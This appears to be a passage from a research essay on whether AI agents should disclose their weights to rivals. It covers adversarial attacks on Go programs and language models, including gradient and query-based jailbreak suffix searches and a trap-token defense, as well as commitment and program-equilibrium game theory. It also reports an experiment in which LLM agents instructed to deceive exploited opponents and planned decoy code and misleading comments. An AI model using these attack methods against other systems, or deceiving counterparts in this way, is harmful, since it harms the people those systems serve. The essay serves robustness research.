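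Xiao and colleagues reduced the number of queries by testing some pixels at random and then testing the neighbors of those that mattered, since important pixels cluster together. This took between about 1,200 and 6,100 queries, depending on how long they searched, and damaged the victim about as much as the full estimate. They also computed a single change from the early frames of a drive and applied it to all the later ones. In this test, estimated gradients worked nearly as well as exact ones, so the main benefit of having the weights was needing fewer queries.

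An image attacker needs the gradient because it changes thousands of pixels at once, each by very little. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker can change each of the 7,056 pixels by at most 0.01, and the gradient for each pixel is either 0.1 or −0.1. If the attacker moves every pixel in the harmful direction, the effects add up to

7,056 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 7.1

If it moves each pixel in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical change in the loss is only

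√7,056 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.08

The gradient makes the attack 84 times stronger, and this advantage grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Random search would almost never find the right direction for thousands of pixels at once.

Attackers have no such advantage with text. They change a few dozen tokens at most, and as Nasr and colleagues point out, small changes in wording can alter a model's behavior greatly and unpredictably, so attackers have to test each swap anyway.

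A rival in a negotiation also sends a few numbers, such as prices, quantities and dates. Like pixel values, these can change by small amounts, so gradients would be accurate for them. But a rival that controls only three numbers can estimate the whole gradient with six queries, at least if the agent returns its probabilities. Exact gradients would help a rival most if it controlled thousands of continuous inputs, for example by choosing what appears in front of an agent's camera.

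A rival couldn't carry out any of these image attacks, though, because they tamper with the victim's own input.

### What each kind of access contributes

In attacks on language models, gradients seem to add little once an attacker can test hundreds of thousands of messages and see the model's output probabilities. The evidence is mainly one comparison with an old gradient method, so a newer algorithm could overturn this conclusion.

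Reading the opponent's activations made an attacker's training up to ten times more efficient in football. It is much less clear that this would help against an opponent with private information. No published experiment appears to have measured how much an attacker that can only send messages to a language model would gain from also reading its activations.

Weights probably help most by allowing unlimited practice in private. The adversary that beat KataGo learned by running KataGo's network billions of times, without using gradients. RAILS needed an average of 173 rounds of 1,024 tests, or about 177,000 tests per request, before it first succeeded against Llama 2. A rival sending one message a second to a live agent would need two days to run that many tests, and the agent's owner could read every message.

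Comparisons between white-box and black-box attacks mostly leave this advantage out. The "black-box" attackers in football practiced unobserved for 50 million steps against a frozen victim, and RAILS had as many evaluations as GCG. A finding that weights add little in such an experiment applies to attackers who already have unlimited, unobserved queries. A rival that meets an agent for the first time in a single negotiation has no such access, so receiving the weights would help it far more.

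How much more the weights add is unknown. Undetected practice has the least direct evidence of the three, even though most of the successful attacks relied on it. No published experiment appears to compare an attacker practicing on a private copy with the same attacker practicing on a live agent whose owner can watch, limit queries and retrain it. The result would depend on how quickly the owner noticed the attack, how well the owner responded, and how much the attacker had learned elsewhere. Pelrine learned to beat Go programs by studying the adversary's games, and Chen and colleagues' trained attacker needed only 20 queries, so a live attack can be short if the practice has already taken place.

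## Can a disclosed agent be made hard to exploit?

Once a rival has an agent's weights, the owner can't stop the rival from practicing on a private copy, but may be able to make that practice less useful. Cryptographers face a similar problem. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army's cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured a full description of it. The modern version of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except its key is public. The key is a short secret that the owner can easily replace and an enemy can only guess. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values.

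### What could serve as the key?

Disclosing an agent's weights does not reveal its random draws, its private information, how long it searches before acting, or any changes its owner later makes to the weights.

Private information is usually too easy to guess to protect a disclosed agent. Suppose a seller's lowest acceptable price is a whole number of dollars between $1,000 and $2,000. There are only 1,001 possibilities, about as many as for a 10-bit key. A rival can run its copy of the agent with each price and use the real agent's replies to rule many of them out. Keeping the amount of search secret is no better, since a rough guess at how much KataGo searched was often enough to attack it.

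Random draws and later changes to the weights are more promising. If neither works, the policy must be hard to exploit even when the rival knows all of it. An equilibrium strategy meets this standard in a two-player zero-sum game, but few trained agents come with any assurance that they are close to one.

### Private random draws

Random draws are like a key in that the agent can make a fresh one for every decision, but the owner must take care to keep them secret. Computers usually calculate random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and anyone with the seed and the program can reproduce the whole sequence. A rival with both the weights and the seed can therefore win every round of rock-paper-scissors, even against an agent that plays each move equally often.

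Choosing each action by a secret random draw hides the action but not the probabilities, so it fully protects the agent only if those probabilities are an equilibrium strategy. Even if every draw stays secret, an agent that favors rock in rock-paper-scissors loses on average to an opponent that always plays paper.

Randomizing also does little about a blunder that the agent makes with high probability. Suppose that in some position the agent plays a losing move 95% of the time and the correct move 5% of the time. The rival only has to steer the game to that position. The owner could flatten the probabilities by raising the sampling temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With T = 2, the chance of the losing move becomes

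√0.95 / (√0.95 + √0.05) ≈ 0.81

so the rival still wins about four times in five. Meanwhile, wherever the agent used to play the right move 95% of the time, it now goes wrong 19% of the time. Temperature treats confident mistakes and confident good moves alike.

A better option is to train several policies and secretly choose one for each game. If the owner picks policy σᵢ with probability qᵢ, the exploitability of the mixture satisfies

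ε(mixture) ≤ q₁ε(σ₁) + q₂ε(σ₂) + … + qₙε(σₙ)

because a rival that doesn't know which policy it faces can't do better than one that does. The gain can be large. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and so does always playing paper or always playing scissors, but choosing one of the three at random each round has an exploitability of 0.

A random mixture of policies does not help if a single reply beats them all. The adversary that captures rings of stones beat KataGo in 97% of games and Leela Zero in 6%, so a secret coin flip between the two programs would have roughly halved its wins. But Kellin Pelrine beat both programs with the same strategy, and an adversary trained against both might find it too. In a long game, an adversary may also work out from the early moves which policy it is facing.

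### Retraining KataGo

The owner can repair a confident blunder only by changing what the agent does in that situation. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the agent practices against attacks or in the positions they produce. Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be a favorable case because the programs are already far stronger than humans, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the ring attack is simple enough that a person can explain the defense to a novice.

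David Wu, KataGo's creator, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions he had written by hand. Go players online found other kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The retrained KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary. But Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023, and the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

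Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defense along with two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and retraining, and the other replaced its convolutional network with a transformer. They trained new attackers against each defended program, with these results:

| Defended program | New attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring adversary, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
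| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" adversary | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring adversary, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | Ring adversary, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

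The December 2023 network had received more than twice as much adversarial training as the May 2023 one, but training the ring adversary further raised its win rate against the newer network from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defense. The 92% presumably comes from games in which KataGo searched less, since the adversary won 65% at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the new attacks to its training, but the next adversary won by building a larger, oblong ring.

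The gift adversary, trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo, found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. Go has a rule against repeating an earlier board position. In this attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange because KataGo trained under this rule and its network receives a list of the moves it forbids. KataGo wouldn't have gained from the exchange even without the rule.

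### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu's training positions could cover only known attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried to find new ones by training KataGo and an adversary in turn. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo.

KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games when it used 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, although the adversaries were weak players. Every adversary used some version of the ring attack, varying the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences matter little to a human defender, but KataGo had to learn each variation almost separately. Once one kind of ring wins, training doesn't push the adversary to find another, so each round exposed KataGo to only a small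 part of the range of possible ring attacks.

To test the final version fairly, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that had never played against the intermediate versions. It also learned a ring attack, and won 81% of games against KataGo with 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% as much computation as training the victim.

The defense made deep search more effective. The same adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and it had stopped improving after 1,401 V100 GPU-days of training. A separately trained adversary also failed against deep search. By contrast, the original ring adversary had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo at the same depth. The adversary from the ninth round still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, but training it took 26% as much computation as training KataGo, compared with 14% for the original attack.

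Whether this is enough protection depends on what a rival stands to gain. A hundred GPUs can do 1,401 GPU-days of work in about two weeks. Needing that much computing might put off someone who wants to win a game of Go, but not a rival bargaining over a large company.

Tseng and colleagues are somewhat hopeful because, in the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. They suggest that faster ways of finding attacks could let a developer train against enough of them to cover the whole space. But faster methods would also help the rival, which can keep searching for as long as it likes after the discloser has sent the file and stopped training.

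Another proposed defense is to update the victim while an attacker is still learning to beat it. The owner could do this if attackers had to practice against the live agent, but could not update an attacker's private copy.

### Different networks, and KataGo since 2024

The transformer program reached the level of top human professionals at 32,768 visits per move. Without retraining, the original ring adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and further training raised the adversary's win rate to the 78% in the table. These results are why Tseng and colleagues suspect that the vulnerability comes from self-play rather than the network.

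Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), report evidence that the network's architecture also matters. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, one purely convolutional and one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games that started from ring positions, the original adversary succeeded 70% of the time against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. The convolutional network was vulnerable even though it had never trained by self-play. Rings may be too rare in both human games and self-play, and some networks may generalize better from the few they see. However, Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and retrained adversaries defeated every defense that Tseng and colleagues tried.

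KataGo has become stronger since those experiments. Its training site lists a larger network from May 2024 and further strong ones from March and April 2026, and volunteers are still generating training games. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, KataGo has also released a transformer network that misreads complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of newly trained attackers against the 2026 networks. In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu discussed circular groups as something Go programs still struggle with.

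The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, with a two-stone handicap in his favour and after months of studying the program. The report describes solid territorial play rather than a ring attack. Shin said that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This is a different kind of weakness, because a program that assumes good replies can miss chances to recover against an opponent who would make mistakes under pressure. Shin was not confident that he could beat KataGo consistently with the same handicap.

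### Training toward an equilibrium

Adversarial training fixes weaknesses after someone finds them. An alternative is to train the agent toward an equilibrium from the start, so that exploitable weaknesses disappear during training. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying this in Go with methods such as the one used to train DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego.

The evidence from other games is mixed. *GARIP* (2026) compares several training methods by freezing each finished agent and training a new attacker against it. In the Coin Game, a simple two-player test environment, attackers averaged −11.3 points against agents trained with the paper's own method and −11.1 against those trained with R-NaD, the method DeepNash uses. They averaged +7.8 against a third method, which pulls the agent's policy toward a fixed reference policy during training. In a set of board games, however,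 ordinary self-play produced the agent that was hardest to exploit, with new attackers winning 25% of games. *GARIP*'s explanation is that self-play works badly when it cycles through strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and that it did not have this problem in these board games.

Both sets of attackers were probably far from best responses. They lost 11 points or three games in four, whereas a rival could roughly break even by playing a copy of the agent against the original, as with AlphaZero. The comparison therefore suggests which agents take longer to exploit, but not how much a determined rival could eventually win.

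As in poker, closely matched agents can differ greatly in robustness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) describes agents for a competitive card game that were closely matched against each other but 28 percentage points apart against a trained best responder. The paper attributes the difference to search during play, but only one attacker was trained against each agent.

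Similar training may help language models. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) uses fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly improves its reply to the others' past strategies. The researchers froze the resulting policies and let an attacker revise its strategy after each match. Policies from all eight methods performed worse over the early rounds, but those from fictitious play kept an advantage over the others. The attacker learned only from past matches, so one with access to the weights might exploit the policies more effectively.

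### Language models that mislead a suffix search

Instead of removing weaknesses, an owner can try to make them hard to find. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, a paper since renamed *Snare*, train a language model to mislead attacks that search for a suffix. They choose 100 trap tokens that are rare in ordinary text and give the model a short round of extra training with four aims:

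- A suffix that contains a trap should have a lower loss than a random one, so that the search drifts toward traps.
- The loss should still stay too high for the attack to work.
- The gradient should point the search toward traps.
- With a trap in the prompt, the model should give a harmless reply that doesn't look like a refusal, so that an attacker who stops at the first non-refusal stops too early.

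An attack should then either stall or find a suffix containing traps, which the owner can detect. The list of traps is somewhat like a secret key, but a rival may be able to recover it from the weights by looking for rare tokens that have favorable gradients across many different prompts.

Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three open models with 100 harmful requests each. The average success rate fell from 53% to about 1%. The paper's summary gives a figure below 0.01%, apparently because it treats the proportion 0.01 as a percentage. Even the 1% is generous, because the models still complied in 124 of the 1,500 attacks, or about 8%. Du and colleagues count 109 of these as failures because the suffix contained a trap token. This makes sense if the owner checks every message for traps and the attacker doesn't know to avoid them.

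In one test, an attacker with the complete list of traps avoided all of them and still failed on all 25 requests, even when the search was allowed up to 4,000 steps. Many defenses have faced less testing than this, but the test was small and used only GCG against one seven-billion-parameter model. GCG was weak even without the defense, succeeding on only four of 25 requests in a similar test. Zero successes in 25 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

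Before the extra training, two other attacks had succeeded on 94% and 89% of requests to the same model. Du and colleagues don't report how either attack performs when the attacker avoids the traps. One of the two accounts for 91 of the 124 successes against the defended models, and all 91 suffixes contained traps. If that attack can find equally good suffixes without traps, the defense is much weaker than it looks. Nasr and colleagues' success against 12 published defenses is a reason to expect that this one is vulnerable too.

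The method may also protect a negotiating agent less well than a chatbot. Part of it works by letting an attacker reach a low loss without the attack succeeding, which isn't possible when the rival's target is the exact command that accepts an offer. The defense could still make a suffix that triggers this command harder to find, but if the rival found one, the agent would accept the offer. Du and colleagues also exclude attacks that work through ordinary meaning, such as the fake notices that worked well in the bargaining experiments.

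### Changing the weights after disclosure

The owner could also retrain the agent after sending the file, so that the rival practices against a version no longer in use. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, each new KataGo usually beat the latest adversary and all the earlier ones when it had at least 16 visits per move. A rival that had prepared against the previous version would therefore have lost most of its games.

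But each new KataGo had trained against those adversaries, whereas a discloser doesn't know what attack its rival has found. Du and colleagues' results suggest that having different weights is not enough. Suffixes built on the ordinary Llama-3-8B worked on an average of 21% of requests to four other open models with completely different weights, but on none of the requests to the version of Llama-3-8B with the extra training, even though the two versions were closely related. What the model learned from the retraining seems to have mattered more than how much its weights changed.

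Retraining also undermines the reason for disclosing the weights, because the rival has inspected an agent that it will not meet. Suppose the owner promises that the change is small: in any situation, the new policy shifts at most a fraction δ of the probability from some actions to others. Over T decisions, the old and new agents then behave differently with a probability of at most

T × δ

If δ is 0.1% and a negotiation takes 20 decisions, this comes to 2%. The rival can still rely on nearly everything it learned from the old weights, but an attack that worked 90% of the time on the old agent will work at least 88% of the time on the new one. A change large enough to stop the attack would also make the inspection unreliable in at least some situations.

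The owner would prefer to change the agent's behavior only in the situations that an attack uses, and an honest owner might manage this by adversarial training. But the rival can't tell such a repair from a change that makes the agent less trustworthy. To reassure the rival, the owner would have to send the new weights or prove what changed some other way. If it sends the weights, the rival can practice against the updated agent.

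## When does an agent gain by being known?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can at best lose nothing by revealing its policy. When the players' interests partly overlap, an agent can do better if its rival knows its policy, because the rival adapts to it. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in the 1950s that a player can improve its outcome by committing itself in advance, for example by handing the decision to a representative with instructions that nobody can withdraw. An AI agent with fixed, disclosed weights could work like such a representative.

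### Committing to a strategy the rival can see

*Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, 2006) illustrates this with a small game. One player chooses a row and the other a column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose first that neither player can commit. Up earns the row player one point more than Down in either column, so the column player expects Up. It chooses Left, which earns it 1 instead of 0, and the row player gets 2.

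If the row player visibly commits to Down, the column player does better with Right, and the row player gets 3. The row player has given up its better move to change the column player's choice.

It can do better still by committing to a mixture. If it plays Up with probability p, the column player earns p from Left and 1 − p from Right. The column player therefore chooses Right whenever p is below 1/2, and the row player earns

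4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p

If the row player plays Up half the time, Left and Right each earn the column player 0.5. The row player then gets 3.5 if the column player breaks the tie by choosing Right, but only 1.5 if it chooses Left. The row player can avoid depending on the tie-break by playing Up 49% of the time, which makes Right strictly better for the column player and earns the row player 3.49.

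In any two-player game, the best commitment of this kind gives the committing player at least as much as any equilibrium without commitment, provided that the other player breaks ties in its favor. This holds because the committing player could always choose its equilibrium strategy. A badly chosen commitment can still leave the player worse off. If the row player commits to Up 60% of the time, the column player chooses Left and the row player gets 1.6, less than it would get without committing.

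Weights suit this kind of commitment because they reveal an agent's probabilities without revealing its random draws. If the column player could also see each draw, it would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and an even mix would earn the row player only 2.5. A record of past behavior reveals too little, because even after watching a hundred games, the column player couldn't tell a 49% chance of Up from a 51% chance. The row player would have to leave a margin, perhaps by playing Up only 40% of the time, and would then earn only 3.4.

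### Programs that read each other

Some games need a more elaborate commitment. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players who meet once will both defect.

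Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, note that no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation in this game. If an agent commits to cooperating with probability q, its rival gets 3q by cooperating and 1 + 4q by defecting. Defecting is always better, so a self-interested rival that has read the agent's policy will defect. The agent then gets 1 − q, which is zero if it always cooperates.

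A conditional strategy can do better. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs a move, either cooperate or defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of CliqueBot earn 3 points each. If either player switches to a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the player who switched earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Game theorists call such a pair a program equilibrium.

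This kind of cooperation breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the programs defect against each other. Neural networks would have the same problem, because different weights can produce identical behavior. For example, reordering a network's internal units along with their connections changes the stored weights but not the outputs.

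Barasz and colleagues' FairBot avoids the problem by looking at what the other program does instead of how its code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. They cooperate anyway, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. The argument goes as follows:

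1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
2. The second FairBot cooperates if A is provable, so a proof of A would make B true. In the same way, a proof of B would make A true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would therefore make "A and B" true.
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Both programs find their proofs and cooperate.

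FairBot is also unexploitable, which Barasz and colleagues define as never cooperating with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only if it has proved that the other program will too. Duclaux and colleagues used proof-checking software to verify the argument for a version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length, as any real program would have to.

Nobody could run such a proof search on a large neural network, but a rival with the weights can simulate the network instead. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that some researchers consider simulation more robust than proof. However, if each program simulates the other, the simulations never end. Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019 by having each program cooperate outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its move. The chain of simulations then ends after 1/ε steps on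 average, and two such programs always cooperate. A program that always defects earns an average of 1 + 4ε against one of them, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation if ε is below 1/2.

Programs that read each other can also exploit unconditional cooperation. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a check before cooperating. It must also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it defects against the unconditional cooperator and gets 5 points to the cooperator's 0.

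When players can read each other's code, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Duclaux and colleagues worked out every equilibrium among eight programs, using slightly different payoffs. In some equilibria both players always cooperate, in others both always defect, as they would without seeing any code, and in one they cooperate part of the time. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs become more common, and every population ended up fully cooperative. That result assumes one answer to an unsolved problem in logic, on which some of the outcomes depend. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations ended up fully cooperative.

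### Language models that write the programs

Theorists devised all these programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests whether language models can understand and write programs for such games. To measure understanding, the researchers gave models 239 Python programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, averaging 76 lines each, and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the programs, and for 84.2% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models were less accurate on programs that randomize.

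In the main experiment, two agents built on the language model Kimi K2 played a series of ten matches. Before each match, each agent wrote a plan in English and then turned it into a Python program. From the second match on, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and the results so far before planning. The programs then played the match, and each could read the other's current code as it played.

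The agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs given above, and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the opponent's color, the opponent loses 2 points.

The researchers gave each agent one of three goals: to maximize its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception, or to do so while misleading the opponent wherever that helped. They ran ten series for each pairing of goals and had GPT-4o label each new program's purpose.

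Agents with the deceptive goal attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defensive programs and rarely tried to exploit anyone, while the pure score maximizers mixed exploitation with defense. The paper plots these rates but doesn't give the numbers. Only 9.9% of the programs written after the first match had no clear link to the opponent's previous program.

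The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, although cooperative agents lost some points to both other types. The researchers also calculated which types would spread in a population if higher-scoring ones became more common. In the Coin Game, the score maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable.

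One deceptive agent's program for the Coin Game shows how an agent can exploit an opponent whose code it has read. The agent noticed that its opponent followed a fixed rule with no randomness, so it wrote a program that tried each possible move, used that rule to predict the reply, and chose the move with the best immediate result. This is a one-step version of the best-response calculations used in poker. The agent also planned to disguise the program with a decoy function and misleading comments, but the version it submitted had neither, and its prediction loop is easy to see.

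In a separate test, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that analyze the opponent's code and cooperate if it looks similar to their own. Two agents wrote their programs independently, and the programs then played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

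The high rate of cooperation may have had little to do with reading code. The prompt encouraged the programs to start by cooperating and suggested falling back on tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Such programs can keep cooperating for many rounds without reading any code. In the main experiment, programs made much less use of the opponent's code after the first match. The study had no comparison group that couldn't see the code, and it did not test a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where repeated play can't explain cooperation.

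### What makes weights binding

In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, the row player has a reason to break its commitment to Down, because once the column player has chosen Right, Up earns the row player 4 and Down only 3. If the column player expects a switch to Up, it will choose Left, and the benefit of committing disappears.

An agent's weights act as a commitment only if the rival knows, before making its own choice, that these weights determine the agent's actions and that nobody will replace them before the interaction ends. The rival also needs to know about the software around the network, since a filter that overrides the network's decisions would break the commitment without changing any weights.

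The amount of certainty required depends on how much the agent is trying to gain. Suppose the rival is the column player and believes with probability r that the disclosed weights will really make the choice. Otherwise, it expects the agent to play Up. If the weights play Up with probability p, the rival chooses Right only if

r(1 − p) > 1/2

When the weights always play Down, the agent earns 3 if r exceeds only 50%. When they play Up a quarter of the time, the agent earns 3.25 if r exceeds 67%. The mixture that earns 3.49 requires the rival to be more than 98% sure.

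Duclaux and colleagues prove a related general result. Suppose each player can always substitute a program that takes a different action but looks the same to the other player. If the players don't choose their programs at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game without visible programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect. Duclaux and colleagues give testing by queries as an example. A program that behaves well on every test can still behave differently on any input it can distinguish from the tests.

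Sending the weights solves this in principle, but the rival can't run its copy on every input, so an agent could still hide a response to some unusual message in weights the rival has inspected.

Someone also has to prevent the agent from replacing the weights it disclosed. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* mentions smart contracts, programs that execute an agreement automatically, as a technology that could help players reach better outcomes. Enforcing the use of a large neural network this way would be harder than enforcing a simple payment rule. The two agents could instead ask a third party they both trust, if they can find one, to run the disclosed weights on computers that neither agent controls.

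An agent bound by a commitment also cannot retrain to fix a mistake that its rival finds. The deceptive agent in the Coin Game, for example, based its predictions on its opponent's code from the previous match. The opponent could have made those predictions wrong by rewriting its program, which a binding commitment would have prevented.

### Weights disclose the mistakes as well

FairBot's whole strategy fits in a few lines of code. Its owner can check every line before disclosing it, and a rival that reads it learns little except the condition for cooperation. A trained network's weights contain its strategy together with every mistake left over from training. The owner can't disclose the strategy without the mistakes, and usually doesn't know what all of them are.

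An agent's strategy may also be harder to find than its flaws. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that weights are a poor way to show another agent a policy, because they are opaque and enormous in number, and different sets of weights can produce the same behavior. A rival that wants to rely on a commitment needs to know how the agent will act in every situation that matters, while a rival that wants to exploit the agent only needs to find one situation in which it goes wrong. Running a private copy helps much more with finding such a flaw. Researchers discovered KataGo's weakness against rings, for example, only when they trained an adversary against a copy of it.

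Such mistakes can undermine the conditional strategies that make disclosure attractive. Suppose an agent's network is supposed to cooperate only with rivals that will cooperate in return. Unlike FairBot, it makes this judgment by recognizing patterns, and a rival with the weights can search for a policy that the network wrongly classifies as cooperative. Let f be the chance that the rival finds one and uses it. The agent then gets 0 with probability f and 3 otherwise, compared with the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. Disclosure pays if

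3(1 − f) > 1

which means that f must be below 2/3. Whether a real agent meets this condition is doubtful if the rival can search for long enough, given that newly trained adversaries beat every defended Go program that Tseng and colleagues tested.

Lin and colleagues propose writing policies as readable code and using language models to interpret them. The owner of a short program has a much better chance of finding its mistakes before a rival does. But readability also helps the rival. In their method, a language model reads the other player's code and writes a best response to it. They tested it on games where the players mostly gain by coordinating. In a game with more conflict, the same method would be a way to exploit the other player, as the deceptive agent did in the Coin Game.

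An agent can also commit to less than its whole policy. In Zhu and colleagues' scheme, each player proposes its own next action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to accept the joint plan. If everyone accepts, the environment enforces the plan. If anyone refuses, every player chooses freely. Zhu and colleagues prove that this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. No player has to reveal how it would act in any other situation.

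The scheme works for deals whose terms the players can state in advance and an outsider can enforce. A rival can't use it to learn an agent's goals or how the agent will behave after the deal, and would want to know both before merging with it.

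## What does an agent risk by opening its weights before a merger?

Two AIs might be able to merge without reading each other's weights. In Dai's 2008 proposal, they build a new AI together, and each only has to check during construction that the new AI will pursue the goals they agreed on. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Unlike a merged corporation, the new AI would also not have to supervise managers and employees whose interests differ from the owners'.

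The AIs still have to agree on the merged AI's goals. If it will maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, each needs to know the other's utility function and how well the other would do alone, because an AI that would do well alone can demand more weight in the average. Both have reasons to lie about these things, and reading the other's model weights seems like a way to catch a lie.

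Checking the new AI may not be simple either. Dai (2008) pointed out in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two AIs that follow standard decision theory may refuse to merge into a third that also follows it, yet agree to merge into one that doesn't. They might then have no single utility function to check it against.

Neither Dai's original proposal nor the later essay *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* discusses whether an AI becomes easier to exploit once another has inspected it.

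### The case for disclosure

Supporters of disclosure can point out that private information ruins deals. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, cite James Fearon's explanation of why countries sometimes fight wars that both would rather avoid: each knows its own strength and has a reason to misrepresent it. They also cite Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary procedure can in general guarantee every mutually beneficial trade without an outside subsidy. AI agents also fail to reach deals, and in a 2017 experiment, one trained by reinforcement learning reached agreement with humans less often than a model trained to imitate people did.

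DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents could avoid these failures if they could make their actions and disclosures depend on each other's commitments. Each agent commits to reveal its private information and play its part if the other has made a matching commitment, and otherwise to reveal nothing and punish the other. Any efficient outcome can then be an equilibrium, as long as each agent gets at least what it could secure while the others punished it.

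In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) argue that ordinary game theory already assumes a good deal of openness. Players who meet once can reach a Nash equilibrium only if each somehow knows what the other will do. If they understand each other that well, they could instead reveal conditional commitments and reach a better outcome, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

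An agent may not have to reveal everything. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player chooses between two moves by comparing the worst outcome that could follow each. The other player truthfully promises to avoid the worst outcome of moving left. The cautious player then moves left, and the other player gets 3 instead of 2.

Refusing to disclose could also hurt an agent beyond a single deal. *Strategic implications* argues that the ability to coordinate with other AIs is probably an important part of an AI's competitiveness. An AI that nobody can inspect might lose out to groups of AIs that merge.

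This is a good argument, especially when both agents disclose at the same time and merge immediately, which leaves little time to misuse the information. But openness doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* cites an earlier study in which reinforcement learning agents that were transparent to each other did not converge on cooperation.

### When inspection reveals a weak point

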